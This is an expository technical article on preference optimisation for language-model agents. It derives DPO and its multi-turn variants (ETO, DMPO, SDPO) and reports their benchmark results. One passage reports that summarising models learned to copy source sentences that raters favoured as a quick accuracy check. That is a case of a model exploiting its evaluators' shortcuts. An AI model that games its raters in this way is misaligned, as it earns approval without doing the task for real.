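# Preference comparisons and long tasks: can one-step preference optimisation scale, and can structured feedback close the gap?

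## What a preference comparison teaches, and what a long task adds

A preference comparison is a judgement that one of two outputs is better than the other, with no score or reason attached. AI developers collect large numbers of these judgements to tune language models, the systems behind chatbots. A rater, who may be a person or another model, sees a prompt and two replies and picks one. Training then shifts the model towards the kind of replies that raters pick. The technique suits tasks where nobody can write down what a good answer is. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Neither poem is correct in the way a president's name is, but a reader can still say which is better.

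Most preference comparisons concern outputs that a rater can read in a minute or so. Developers also want models to act as agents, carrying out tasks with many steps by searching, writing code, sending messages and spending money. It is unclear whether comparisons still work for these tasks, because planning matters and the effect of an action may show late. It is also unclear whether more structured feedback, such as a formal rule, the output of a solver, a named concept or a rubric, can supply what a comparison alone leaves out. Both questions depend on how a comparison becomes a training signal.

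### From a verdict to a reward

People find it hard to give consistent marks. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, ran into this in early experiments, and found on synthetic tasks that comparisons were almost as useful as absolute numbers. Training still needs numbers, though, and the usual way to get them is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that every output y has a hidden reward r(s, y), where s is the situation (here just the prompt), and that the chance of a rater preferring one output depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

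P(y₁ beats y₂ | s) = σ( r(s, y₁) − r(s, y₂) ), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

The function σ turns a difference into a probability: 0 gives 50%, 1 gives about 73%, and 3 gives about 95%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points predicts who will win. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to make the recorded verdicts as likely as possible, which means minimising −log σ( r(winner) − r(loser) ) over the data. Since only differences count, adding the same amount to the reward of every reply to a prompt doesn't change any prediction, and a later method relies on this.

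Human preference judgments are noisy. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with their hired labellers 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another.

The next stage uses the reward to change the model. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, written π(y|s). They also keep a frozen copy from before this stage, the reference policy, written ρ(y|s) here. Training maximises

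average of r(s, y) − β · KL(π ‖ ρ)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log( π(y|s) / ρ(y|s) ) over the outputs that the policy produces. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part, and β sets the price of parting. Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the outputs varied, and it keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is still valid. In their style tasks, where raters judged only the style of a text, it was also what kept the text coherent and on topic.

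### The one-step derivation of direct preference optimisation

Until 2023, the standard method was to fit a reward model to the comparisons and then run reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a separate reward model is unnecessary. Their method, DPO, trains the policy directly on the comparisons.

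Fix one prompt s. The objective above is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of r(s, y) − β log( π(y|s) / ρ(y|s) ). Now define a normalising term

Z(s) = sum over all possible outputs y of ρ(y|s) · exp( r(s, y) / β )

With a little algebra the objective becomes

β log Z(s) − β · KL( π ‖ ρ · exp(r/β) / Z(s) )

The first term does not depend on the policy at all. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions match. So the best policy is

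π(y|s) = ρ(y|s) · exp( r(s, y) / β ) / Z(s)

which is the reference policy reweighted towards outputs with high reward. Nobody can use this formula as it stands, because Z(s) sums over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round and solved for the reward:

r(s, y) = β log( π(y|s) / ρ(y|s) ) + β log Z(s)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both outputs answer the same prompt, so the same β log Z(s) appears in both, and the subtraction removes it. With y⁺ for the chosen output and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss for one comparison is

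L = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺|s) / ρ(y⁺|s) ) − β log( π(y⁻|s) / ρ(y⁻|s) ) )

Everything in this line is a probability that the two models can compute. Z cancels only if s is the same on both sides. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* that Z depends on the current state, so it no longer cancels in this way over many turns.

Suppose β = 0.1 and, partway through training, the log-ratio log(π/ρ) is +2 for the chosen reply and −1 for the rejected one. The policy is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference policy to write the chosen reply, and about 0.37 times as likely to write the rejected one. The implied rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, up to the constant that cancels. The margin is 0.3, so the predicted preference for the chosen reply is σ(0.3), or about 57%. It was 50% at the start of training, when the policy and the reference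 policy were identical. A prediction of 90% would need a margin of about 2.2, which means a gap of 22 between the log-ratios instead of 3. Small shifts per token can produce that gap, because the log-probability of a reply is a sum over its tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time). For two replies of 100 tokens each, a shift of 0.11 per token, up in the chosen reply and down in the rejected one, is enough.

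The loss depends only on the margin. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 also give 0.3, even though the policy has then become less likely to write either reply. Lambert describes DPO runs in which the probability of both replies falls and that of the rejected one falls further, and adds that the exact effect is not well understood. DPO spread anyway because it is simple. Zephyr-β used it in October 2023, and Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 later used it or a variant. Reinforcement learning did slightly better in several controlled comparisons, possibly because DPO usually learns from replies that earlier or different models wrote.

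### From clips of a game to whole replies

Early work on learning from comparisons used tasks with many steps rather than single replies. Christiano and colleagues worked with simulated robots and Atari games, where an agent takes many actions and each one changes what comes next. Raters watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which they preferred. The reward model gave a number to every moment, and the sum over each clip went into the Bradley–Terry formula. A reinforcement learning algorithm then handled the planning by maximising the predicted reward over the long run.

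Agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward across eight robot tasks. Another 900 comparisons, given in less than an hour, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour nobody had a reward function for. But in the game Qbert, the agent trained on human preferences never got past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of that game are confusing to judge. Longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame. The clips also usually began in different situations, which made preferences between them harder to interpret.

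Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models two years later. Their raters compared whole continuations of a text, 24 tokens long in the style tasks, and the reward model gave each continuation one number. People preferred the continuations of a model tuned with 5,000 comparisons to those of the untuned model 86% of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes the simplification explicitly. Its training environment presents a prompt, receives a response, gives a reward and ends the episode. The paper calls this a bandit environment, after the one-armed bandit, a slot machine where each pull pays out or doesn't and has no effect on the next. DPO also assumes that an episode consists of one prompt and one response.

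One can object that a reply is itself a sequence of tokens. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derived DPO again with each token as an action. The derivation works because text is an unusually simple environment. The next situation is the text so far plus the new token, with no chance involved, and both replies start from the same prompt. An agent's environment also contains much that the model did not write, such as search results, error messages and answers from other people. The researchers also altered a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level job to a management one. The rewards implied by the trained model picked out the altered words. This is encouraging, but it is a qualitative result from a few examples, and the researchers ask for larger studies.

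### The vocabulary of long tasks

Suppose an agent has 20 steps to organise a workshop. It must book a room before it invites speakers, it must never overspend, and it should leave attendees wanting to return.

The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process. As Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, it consists of

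- a set of states, or situations;
- a set of actions;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action;
- a reward rule, which gives a number for each state and action;
- a discount factor, which can make later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything relevant, such as the money left, the bookings and the invitations already sent. Often the agent observes only part of the state (for example, it cannot tell whether a speaker has read the email), which makes the process partially observable. A trajectory is the full sequence of situations and actions in one attempt. The number of steps in a trajectory is the horizon, H, which is 20 here.

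Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, use these terms to place preference tuning next to agent tasks. In their account preference tuning is a degenerate decision process with a horizon of one. Applied to the workshop, the contrast looks like this:

| | Preference tuning on single replies | The workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Situations | one prompt | a new situation after every step |
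| Actions | a text | texts, plus bookings, payments and searches |
| What follows an action | the episode ends | the environment changes, partly by chance |
| Reward | one number for the reply | a number at the end, numbers along the way, or both |
| Horizon | 1 | 20 |

An outcome reward is one score at the end of a trajectory, such as the share of attendees who say they would come again. A step reward is a score for an intermediate step, such as a point for a confirmed room. Agent research still commonly uses outcome rewards alone. For example, *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) trains agents on tool use and coding with a single reward for completing the task.

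An outcome reward alone does not identify which steps caused the result. Working that out is called credit assignment. In most decision problems, feedback arrives late and, as Pignatelli and colleagues put it, with "little insight as to which actions caused it", so good luck is hard to tell from good decisions. If the workshop goes badly, the cause may be the windowless room from step 2, the choice of speakers at step 7, or a rail strike.

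One way to find out is a rollout estimate, which is the average result of finishing the task several times from a given step. If seven of eight attempts succeed when they start just before the speakers are chosen, and five of eight when they start just after, the estimated value has dropped from 0.875 to 0.625. That suggests a poor choice, although with eight attempts it could easily be chance. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) lists several methods that use simulations of this kind to label the steps of a solution. The estimate depends on the policy that finishes the task, since a step that a weak agent cannot build on may be fine for a strong one. It also requires returning to an earlier step, which is easy for a mathematics problem but impossible for a workshop with real guests unless someone builds a simulator.

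### Three problems inside one question

"Does it scale?" combines separate problems with the mathematics of the loss, the information in the verdict, and the rater's ability to foresee consequences. Solving one does little to solve the other two.

Two attempts at organising the workshop share a situation only at step 1. By step 2, one agent has reserved a university hall and the other is still collecting quotes, so the term Z(s) has a different value for each attempt and no longer cancels. The loss also needs an assumption about what a verdict measures. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people prefer the clip with more reward inside it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) doubt this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, using the example of two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading for the wall but has not hit it when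 the clip ends. In the second, the car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip contains more reward, because the scrape lowers the reward in the second and the crash happens after the first clip ends, yet most people would presumably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far a clip departs from the best available decisions, and this model predicted human choices better in their test, a small grid world.

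The two assumptions coincide when chance plays no part, both segments start in the same state, and both run to the end of the task. Two replies to one prompt meet these conditions, so the usual way of tuning language models follows from either assumption, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes. Two excerpts from the middle of the workshop would generally not meet the conditions, so the choice of assumption matters there.

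Even a perfect loss function can use only the information in the verdict, and a choice between two options carries at most one bit, whether the options are two sentences or two attempts of 20 steps. How many comparisons a long task then requires is a separate theoretical question. Lambert makes the related point that modelling preferences at best compresses the many dimensions of what people value into a single number. Suppose that in attempt A an agent invites the speakers before booking a room, but this causes no problems and the event delights the attendees. In attempt B the agent does everything in order, but the event is dull. A rater may pick A only because the attendees enjoyed it, but training on the whole trajectory favours every step of A over the steps of B, including the premature invitations. More comparisons can correct this if premature invitations also appear in losing attempts.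 A note such as "invitations went out at step 4, room booked at step 6" would correct it immediately, which is the main attraction of structured feedback.

A rater can give detailed reasons for a preference and still misjudge what an output will lead to. *RLHS* (2025) argues that an output's helpfulness often lies in its consequences, which depend on what the user does next, and that ordinary feedback therefore places a "burden of foresight" on the evaluator. Raters take shortcuts even when the text is brief and nothing follows from it. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarising models that learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and raters preferred the results to summaries written by people. As one explanation, Ziegler and colleagues suggest that some raters used copying as a quick check of accuracy. Foresight is harder in the workshop, where a rater who sees the agent take the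 cheaper room at step 2 has to guess how that will affect the attendees' mood 18 steps later. The order of bookings and the state of the budget require no such guess, because a short program can read both from the agent's log at any step.

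## Applying direct preference optimisation to whole agent trajectories

The simplest way to extend DPO to an agent is to treat a whole attempt at a task as one long reply. Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) did this in *Trial and Error* with a method called exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO). They first trained a small open model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, to copy expert trajectories (behavioural cloning). The cloned agent then tried every training task once, and the environment gave each attempt a final score between 0 and 1. If the agent's score differed from the expert's, the two trajectories became a preference pair, with the higher-scoring one as the winner. An outcome reward, rather than a human rater, therefore determined each preference.

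The loss is the DPO loss with one log-ratio for each turn:

L = −log σ( β Σ ℓ⁺ₜ − β Σ ℓ⁻ₜ ), where ℓₜ = log( π(aₜ|sₜ) / ρ(aₜ|sₜ) )

The plus sign marks the winning trajectory and the minus sign the losing one. The state sₜ is the whole history so far (the task, the agent's earlier actions and the environment's replies), and aₜ is what the agent writes at turn t, including its reasoning. The environment's replies don't add terms to the sums, because the agent did not write them. The trained agent then explores again and produces new failures to learn from.

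Song and colleagues used three simulated environments. In WebShop the agent buys a product that fits a description, which takes the experts 4.9 turns on average. ScienceWorld consists of school science experiments described in text (14.4 turns), and ALFWorld of household chores (10.1 turns), which the agent either completes or fails. ScienceWorld and ALFWorld also have test sets with unfamiliar tasks, such as boiling lead after training on boiling water. The average rewards, out of 100, were:

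| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, unfamiliar | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| Cloning plus the agent's own successes | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| Cloning, then PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| Cloning, then ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

ETO beat proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in every comparison. The comparison with the second row is more informative, because that agent also explored but learned only from its successes. On unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks, that agent gained 1.3 points over cloning and ETO gained 12, so agents seem to learn something from failures that they did not learn from extra successes.

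Further rounds of exploration and training did not keep improving the agent, though. On WebShop and ScienceWorld, performance rose for two rounds and began to decline after the third. On ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and after the second the agent performed worse than with cloning alone. Song and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since every round uses the same expert trajectories and tasks. ETO also depends on a reasonably good starting model. When applied to the untuned model on WebShop, it lowered the average reward from 17.9 to 12.5, while training on the model's own successes raised it to 48.4.

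Song and colleagues also tried comparing single actions. They followed the expert up to some turn, let the agent choose the next action, and judged that action by the final reward. With the original settings this reduced the WebShop score to 8.3, and gentler settings only brought it back to 62.8. They suspect that the final reward is a poor measure of a single action. They acknowledge a similar problem with comparing whole trajectories, because ETO treats a failed attempt as wrong from its first turn, even if the agent made its first mistake at turn 3.

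### Deriving a loss with a constant Z

ETO reuses the one-step derivation, replacing "reply" with "trajectory". The one-step formula makes high-reward outputs more likely, so ETO tacitly assumes that an agent can do this for a whole trajectory, when it controls only its own text and not the environment's responses. Shi and colleagues also object that the normalising term Z changes with the state. They propose direct multi-turn preference optimisation (DMPO), which alters the penalty so that Z is constant.

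The derivation starts from the occupancy measure, which is the share of its time that an agent spends in state s taking action a, with later turns counting for less. For a trajectory of T turns, numbered from t = 0, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, it is

d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) / (1 − γᵀ) · Σ γᵗ · P( sₜ = s and aₜ = a, under π )

The fraction in front makes the shares add up to 1. DMPO penalises differences between the occupancy measures of the new policy and the reference policy, so training aims to maximise

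average of r(s, a) over d^π − β · KL( d^π ‖ d^ρ )

Shi and colleagues also have a practical reason for this penalty. A cloned agent that makes a small mistake may land in a state no expert visited, where it has not learned what to do and so makes further mistakes. A penalty on the states an agent visits should favour actions that lead back to familiar ones.

The algebra of the one-step case carries over, with d in the place of π:

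d*(s, a) = d^ρ(s, a) · exp( r(s, a) / β ) / Z

r(s, a) = β log( d*(s, a) / d^ρ(s, a) ) + β log Z

This Z is a sum over all pairs of states and actions, so it has the same value at every turn of every trajectory.

Shi and colleagues then apply the Bradley–Terry model to the discounted sum of rewards, Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ). Each trajectory's sum contains β log Z multiplied by 1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹, which equals (1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, this multiplier is 4.1 for a trajectory of 5 turns and 6.5 for one of 10, so Z still does not cancel unless the lengths match. The length normalisation divides each trajectory's sum by its own multiplier, which leaves one β log Z on each side, and the subtraction removes it.

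The loss still contains occupancy measures, which nobody can compute without knowing how the environment behaves. But only ratios matter. Since a state is the full history, a single route leads to it, and the probability of that route is a product of the agent's choices and the environment's replies. The replies have the same probabilities under both policies and cancel:

log( d^π(sₜ, aₜ) / d^ρ(sₜ, aₜ) ) = ℓ₀ + ℓ₁ + … + ℓₜ

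(The product printed in the paper stops the agent's choices one turn earlier, but the published weights follow only if turn t is in it.) The first log-ratio, ℓ₀, appears in this sum at every turn of the trajectory, and the last one appears only at the final turn. Collecting the terms gives

L = −log σ( β Σ φ(t, T⁺) ℓ⁺ₜ − β Σ φ(t, T⁻) ℓ⁻ₜ )

φ(t, T) = γᵗ (1 − γᵀ⁻ᵗ) / (1 − γᵀ)

where T⁺ and T⁻ are the lengths of the winning and losing trajectories. The only difference from ETO's loss is the weight φ. For γ = 0.9 and T = 10 the weights are

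| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

The first three turns have 55% of the total weight and the last three have 8%. That suits a task like the workshop, where an early choice of room limits everything afterwards. It suits WebShop less well, because the final purchase determines the score. At γ = 0 only the first turn counts, so the method becomes one-step DPO. As γ approaches 1, the weights approach 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0.1. No value of γ gives the equal weights that ETO uses.

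### Weak points in the derivation

Shi and colleagues describe the loss as a good approximation, and add that in general no loss function can rigorously optimise the objective in changing environments with many turns. The difficulty is that the formula for d* adjusts each state-action pair separately, but an agent cannot reach a particular turn 5 more often without also passing more often through the turn 4 that leads there. With an outcome reward, the last turn receives all the reward, so the formula increases visits to successful last turns while leaving the earlier turns in their old proportions, which no policy can do if success depends on earlier choices.

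Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) make two further criticisms in *SDPO*, a paper on agents for social conversation. They describe the length normalisation as heuristic, because Shi and colleagues introduce it to remove Z without rigorous justification. They also say that DMPO counts γ twice, in the occupancy measure and in the discounted sum of rewards.

The double counting seems the less serious of the two problems. The factor γᵗ inside the occupancy measure is the same for both policies, so it cancels in the ratio, and the final weights contain only the discount from the sum. Removing that discount too would leave weights of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and so on, which still favour early turns.

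The normalisation has larger effects. Dividing by length assumes that a verdict measures something like average reward per turn rather than total reward. With γ = 0.9 and all the reward on the last turn, a five-turn attempt that scores 0.5 has a normalised value of 0.080, while a ten-turn attempt with a perfect score has 0.059. The model therefore predicts that the five-turn attempt will usually win, although the training data ranks attempts by final score alone.

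Turns that appear in both trajectories are also a problem for DMPO. Suppose the winner takes 5 turns, the loser takes 10, and their first three turns are identical. ETO's loss correctly cancels these turns, since they cannot explain the difference in outcome. DMPO gives the third turn a weight of 0.54 in the short trajectory and 0.71 in the long one, so training makes the shared action less likely only because the losing attempt was longer. It is unclear how often this matters in practice, since agents that write out their reasoning rarely produce exactly the same turn twice.

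### The telescoping argument

Under one condition the plain trajectory loss needs no repair at all. Let V(s) be the most that an agent can still gain from state s, counting all future reward minus all future penalty. The one-step formula then holds at every turn if the reward r gives way to the reward plus the value of whatever comes next, and V(sₜ) takes the place of β log Z(sₜ). Write cₜ for luck, meaning the value of the state that actually followed minus the average value of the states that could have followed. For the best policy:

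1. β ℓₜ = rₜ + average of V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)
2. β ℓₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) − cₜ
3. β Σ ℓₜ = Σ rₜ − V(s₀) − Σ cₜ
4. Σ rₜ = β Σ ℓₜ + V(s₀) + Σ cₜ

The third line sums the second over all turns. Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel, and the value after the last turn is zero. Both trajectories begin with the same task, so V(s₀) cancels in the comparison. If the environment is deterministic, every cₜ is zero too. The difference in total reward is then exactly β Σ ℓ⁺ₜ − β Σ ℓ⁻ₜ, the quantity inside ETO's loss, even if the trajectories differ in length.

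So the plain loss is not wrong just because Z depends on the state. Rafailov and colleagues relied on the same cancellation when they derived DPO at the token level. They suggested that training on full agent trajectories could teach good exploration, and cited ETO as a promising sign. The cancellation argument gives ETO the formal guarantee that Ma and colleagues say it lacks, provided the environment is deterministic.

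In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) worked out the version of the loss for random replies, which includes the luck term. Their agents solve mathematics problems by writing code, running it and reading the output. The same code nearly always gives the same output, so they could drop the luck term and use the plain loss. They judged trajectories only by the final answer. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, already fine-tuned on worked solutions, improved from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.1% to 51.2% on the harder MATH set.

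Chance can affect which attempt turns out better. Suppose an agent organising the workshop sends the same invitation in two attempts. The speaker accepts in the first, leaving a situation worth 0.9, and declines in the second, leaving one worth 0.5. If both answers are equally likely, the average is 0.7, so luck contributes +0.2 to the first attempt and −0.2 to the second. The plain loss has no term for this difference of 0.4, so training with it can only attribute the better result to whatever the agent did differently, perhaps the wording of a later email. Xiong and colleagues conclude that with random replies, for instance from a person or another model, the loss is biased and does not lead to the best policy.

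They also bound the error, showing that total luck stays below four times the square root of the summed variances of the individual turns with probability at least 0.9. If every turn is equally uncertain, quadrupling the number of turns doubles the bound. They propose training a second network to estimate V, using it to estimate the luck, and adding that estimate to the loss as a correction. This gives up much of DPO's simplicity, and they note that it blurs the line with ordinary reinforcement learning. They leave the correction for future work.

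Song et al. and Shi et al. both define the environment as a rule that gives one next state for each state and action, so by this definition their benchmarks meet the condition. But the agents do not see the full state. If nothing indicates where a mug is, an agent that finds it in the first cupboard it opens has been lucky, even though the mug's location was fixed. This luck counts as chance in the telescoping argument because V depends on what the agent knows.

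### What the experiments show about the two losses

Shi and colleagues compared DMPO with plain DPO on the same three environments, using expert trajectories as winners. In the noisy setting, the losing trajectories came from a fine-tuned model and included many with repeated actions or meaningless words. The average rewards, rescaled to 100 and averaged over three training runs, were:

| Model and loss | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, unfamiliar | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unfamiliar |
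|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, DPO | 64.1 | 60.1 | 57.6 | 47.4 | 54.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, DMPO | 66.6 | 61.9 | 58.4 | 43.3 | 55.0 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 63.7 | 70.0 | 62.9 | 74.5 | 88.3 |
| Mistral-7B, DMPO | 64.3 | 70.8 | 65.1 | 74.2 | 88.8 |

DMPO scored higher than plain DPO in eight of the ten comparisons, but usually by less than two points, and some of the gaps are no larger than the variation between runs. Plain DPO did better on familiar ALFWorld tasks with both models, by four points with Llama. DMPO also has an additional setting, γ, whose value Shi and colleagues chose from ten candidates.

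In the clean setting, they removed the noisy trajectories and reran ETO for comparison. DMPO scored 70.1 on WebShop against 69.8 for ETO, 72.4 against 68.5 on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, and 61.7 against 61.1 on unfamiliar ones. Only the gap on familiar ScienceWorld tasks is sizeable. Song and colleagues originally reported ETO scores of 73.8 and 65.0 on familiar and unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks, both higher than DMPO's. Their cloned agent also scored 67.4 on the familiar tasks, compared with 56.8 for the one in the later paper. Differences in the starting model and tuning could easily outweigh the difference between the losses.

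The best evidence for DMPO comes from an experiment in which Shi and colleagues sorted the noisy losing trajectories into three groups by length and trained on equal numbers from each. On ScienceWorld, the performance of plain DPO fell quickly as the losing trajectories grew longer, while DMPO held up. This is consistent with the telescoping argument. An exact loss has its minimum in the right place given enough data, but these agents learned from a few thousand tasks at most. If a losing trajectory repeats the same useless action twenty times, that action counts twenty times in the margin, so plain DPO can widen the margin by making it less likely and learn little about the turns that mattered. Smaller values of γ, which reduce the weight of late turns, worked better with noisy data, and larger values worked better with clean data. This suggests that φ helps mainly by giving bad late turns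 less weight, and the constant Z may have little to do with the improvement.

### Stability on longer control tasks

*Stability of Preference Alignment for Multi-Turn Control with LLM Policies*, a 2025 workshop paper, examined when such methods fail. It used two tasks, a gridworld written out as tokens and a shared-control racing game that requires planning far ahead, to compare DPO with three alternatives. The first, contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), is another loss on pairs of good and bad outputs. The second, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is a reinforcement learning method that samples several attempts at a task and rewards each one relative to the group's average. The third is GRPO with a penalty for straying from demonstrated behaviour.

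DPO and CPO risked making the policy worse when the data lacked valid negatives, meaning losing examples that are actually bad. A failed attempt isn't always a valid negative, since a driver who crashes at the last corner may have steered well until then. Both methods also struggled to recover several distinct ways of doing a task from the pretrained model. If a car can pass an obstacle on either side, but the winning example passes on the left and the losing one on the right, the agent learns to avoid the right. Adding the penalty to GRPO made it more robust in some tasks but not all.

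Reinforcement learning can be unstable over many turns as well. *Turn-PPO* (2025) reports that GRPO runs collapsed on multi-turn tasks from WebShop and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. PPO was more stable, and a variant that treats each turn as one action was the most stable and scored highest in most cases. PPO's low scores in the ETO experiments, such as 22.1 on ALFWorld, may therefore be due as much to Song and colleagues' setup as to the algorithm itself.

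## Comparing segments and sub-tasks instead of whole trajectories

A comparison of two whole trajectories does not show which turns decided the result. Comparing single actions is more precise, but it requires noisy estimates of what each action was worth. Researchers have therefore tried comparing units in between, such as a few turns of a conversation or one sub-task of a household chore.

### The noise in single-step comparisons

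The usual baseline for single steps is iterative step-level process refinement (IPR), from *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (2024). At each step of an expert trajectory, the agent proposes its own action from the same history. IPR uses rollouts to estimate the value of each step, then trains the agent on the contrast between the better and the worse action.

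The standard error of a rollout estimate is √( p(1 − p) / n ), where p is the true chance of success and n is the number of rollouts. With p = 0.5 and five rollouts, it is about 0.22. A comparison needs two such estimates, and the standard error of their difference is about 0.32. If one action succeeds 60% of the time and another 40%, then with five rollouts each, the better action gets the higher estimate in 63% of comparisons, the two tie in 20%, and the worse action gets the higher estimate in 17%. Reducing the standard error of each estimate to 0.05 would take 100 rollouts per action.

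Even a handful of rollouts per step requires many model calls. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, counted about 750,000 calls to prepare IPR's data for ALFWorld, compared with about 30,000 for ETO. An estimate from one rollout has a standard error of 0.5 on a task that succeeds half the time, and this noise may also explain why Song and colleagues failed when they judged single actions by the final reward.

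Comparing whole trajectories requires no such estimates, but the loss then penalises every turn of the losing attempt. Ma and colleagues point out a further problem with conversations. If an agent restarts a conversation from the beginning, the other party has many chances to behave differently, so a better score may have little to do with the agent.

### Resampling from the faulty turn

Ma and colleagues' method, segment-level direct preference optimisation (SDPO), compares a few turns around a mistake. They tested it on SOTOPIA, a simulated environment where two agents with private goals talk to each other, for example to negotiate a price. GPT-4o scores how far an agent achieved its goal (0 to 10) and what happened to the relationship (−5 to 5). After cloning expert conversations into an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the researchers built their training pairs as follows:

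1. The agent holds a conversation and scores below 7 on its goal.
2. GPT-4o picks a turn that mattered for the goal and that the agent could have handled better.
3. The agent replays the conversation five times from just before that turn. The best replay becomes the winner, provided it beats the original.
4. GPT-4o selects the part of the winner that earned the higher score, which leaves out pleasantries and the like.
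5. A stretch of the same length from the original conversation becomes the loser.

The equal lengths are there to remove the normalising term Z, which is constant in DMPO's derivation and so cancels here without any length normalisation. The resulting loss is the plain one, restricted to the chosen turns:

L = −log σ( β Σ ℓ⁺ₜ − β Σ ℓ⁻ₜ ), summed over the turns of the segment

The equal weights in this formula don't actually follow from the occupancy measures that Ma and colleagues start from. The occupancy ratio at each turn contains the log-ratios of all earlier turns as well, so a three-turn segment should have weights of 3, 2 and 1. The telescoping argument is a better justification. Both segments start from the same history, so for the best policy

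β Σ ℓ⁺ₜ − β Σ ℓ⁻ₜ = ( Σ r⁺ₜ + V(end⁺) ) − ( Σ r⁻ₜ + V(end⁻) ) − difference in luck

where V(end) is the value of the situation in which a segment stops. This requires the verdict to count what is still to come after the segment, but it does not require equal lengths.

The scores on SOTOPIA were:

| Training | Goal, talking to a copy of itself | Goal, talking to GPT-4o | Average of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
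| Cloning only | 7.81 | 7.53 | 5.16 |
| Cloning plus the winning conversations | 7.76 | 7.65 | 5.17 |
| DPO on the faulty turn alone | 7.95 | 7.80 | 5.34 |
| DMPO | 8.28 | 8.00 | 5.43 |
| ETO | 8.29 | 8.02 | 5.45 |
| SDPO | 8.56 | 8.13 | 5.63 |

The average includes the relationship scores and a third conversation partner, GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o averaged 5.17 as an agent. Imitating the winning conversations barely improved the scores, so the contrast with the losing ones seems to matter. ETO and DMPO did worse than SDPO even though they trained on better winning conversations. Their winners were better because starting afresh gave the agent more room to find a good conversation.

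Ma and colleagues then varied the segments. These are the goal scores when the agent talked to a copy of itself:

| Turns in the losing segment | Turns in the winning segment | Goal score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.95 |
| 3 | 3 | 8.40 |
| 5 | 5 | 8.34 |
| chosen by GPT-4o | same | 8.56 |
| 1 | 3 | 7.77 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.07 |
| 3 | 1 | collapsed |
| 5 | 3 | collapsed |
| all remaining turns | all remaining turns | 8.19 |

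Unequal segments did worse than equal ones, and training collapsed when the losing segment was the longer one. Ma and colleagues see this as support for their derivation. The lengths in the last row are usually unequal too, yet the result is fairly good, which they attribute to a smaller imbalance. The result also fits the telescoping argument, in which lengths stop mattering once both sides start at the same point and run to the end.

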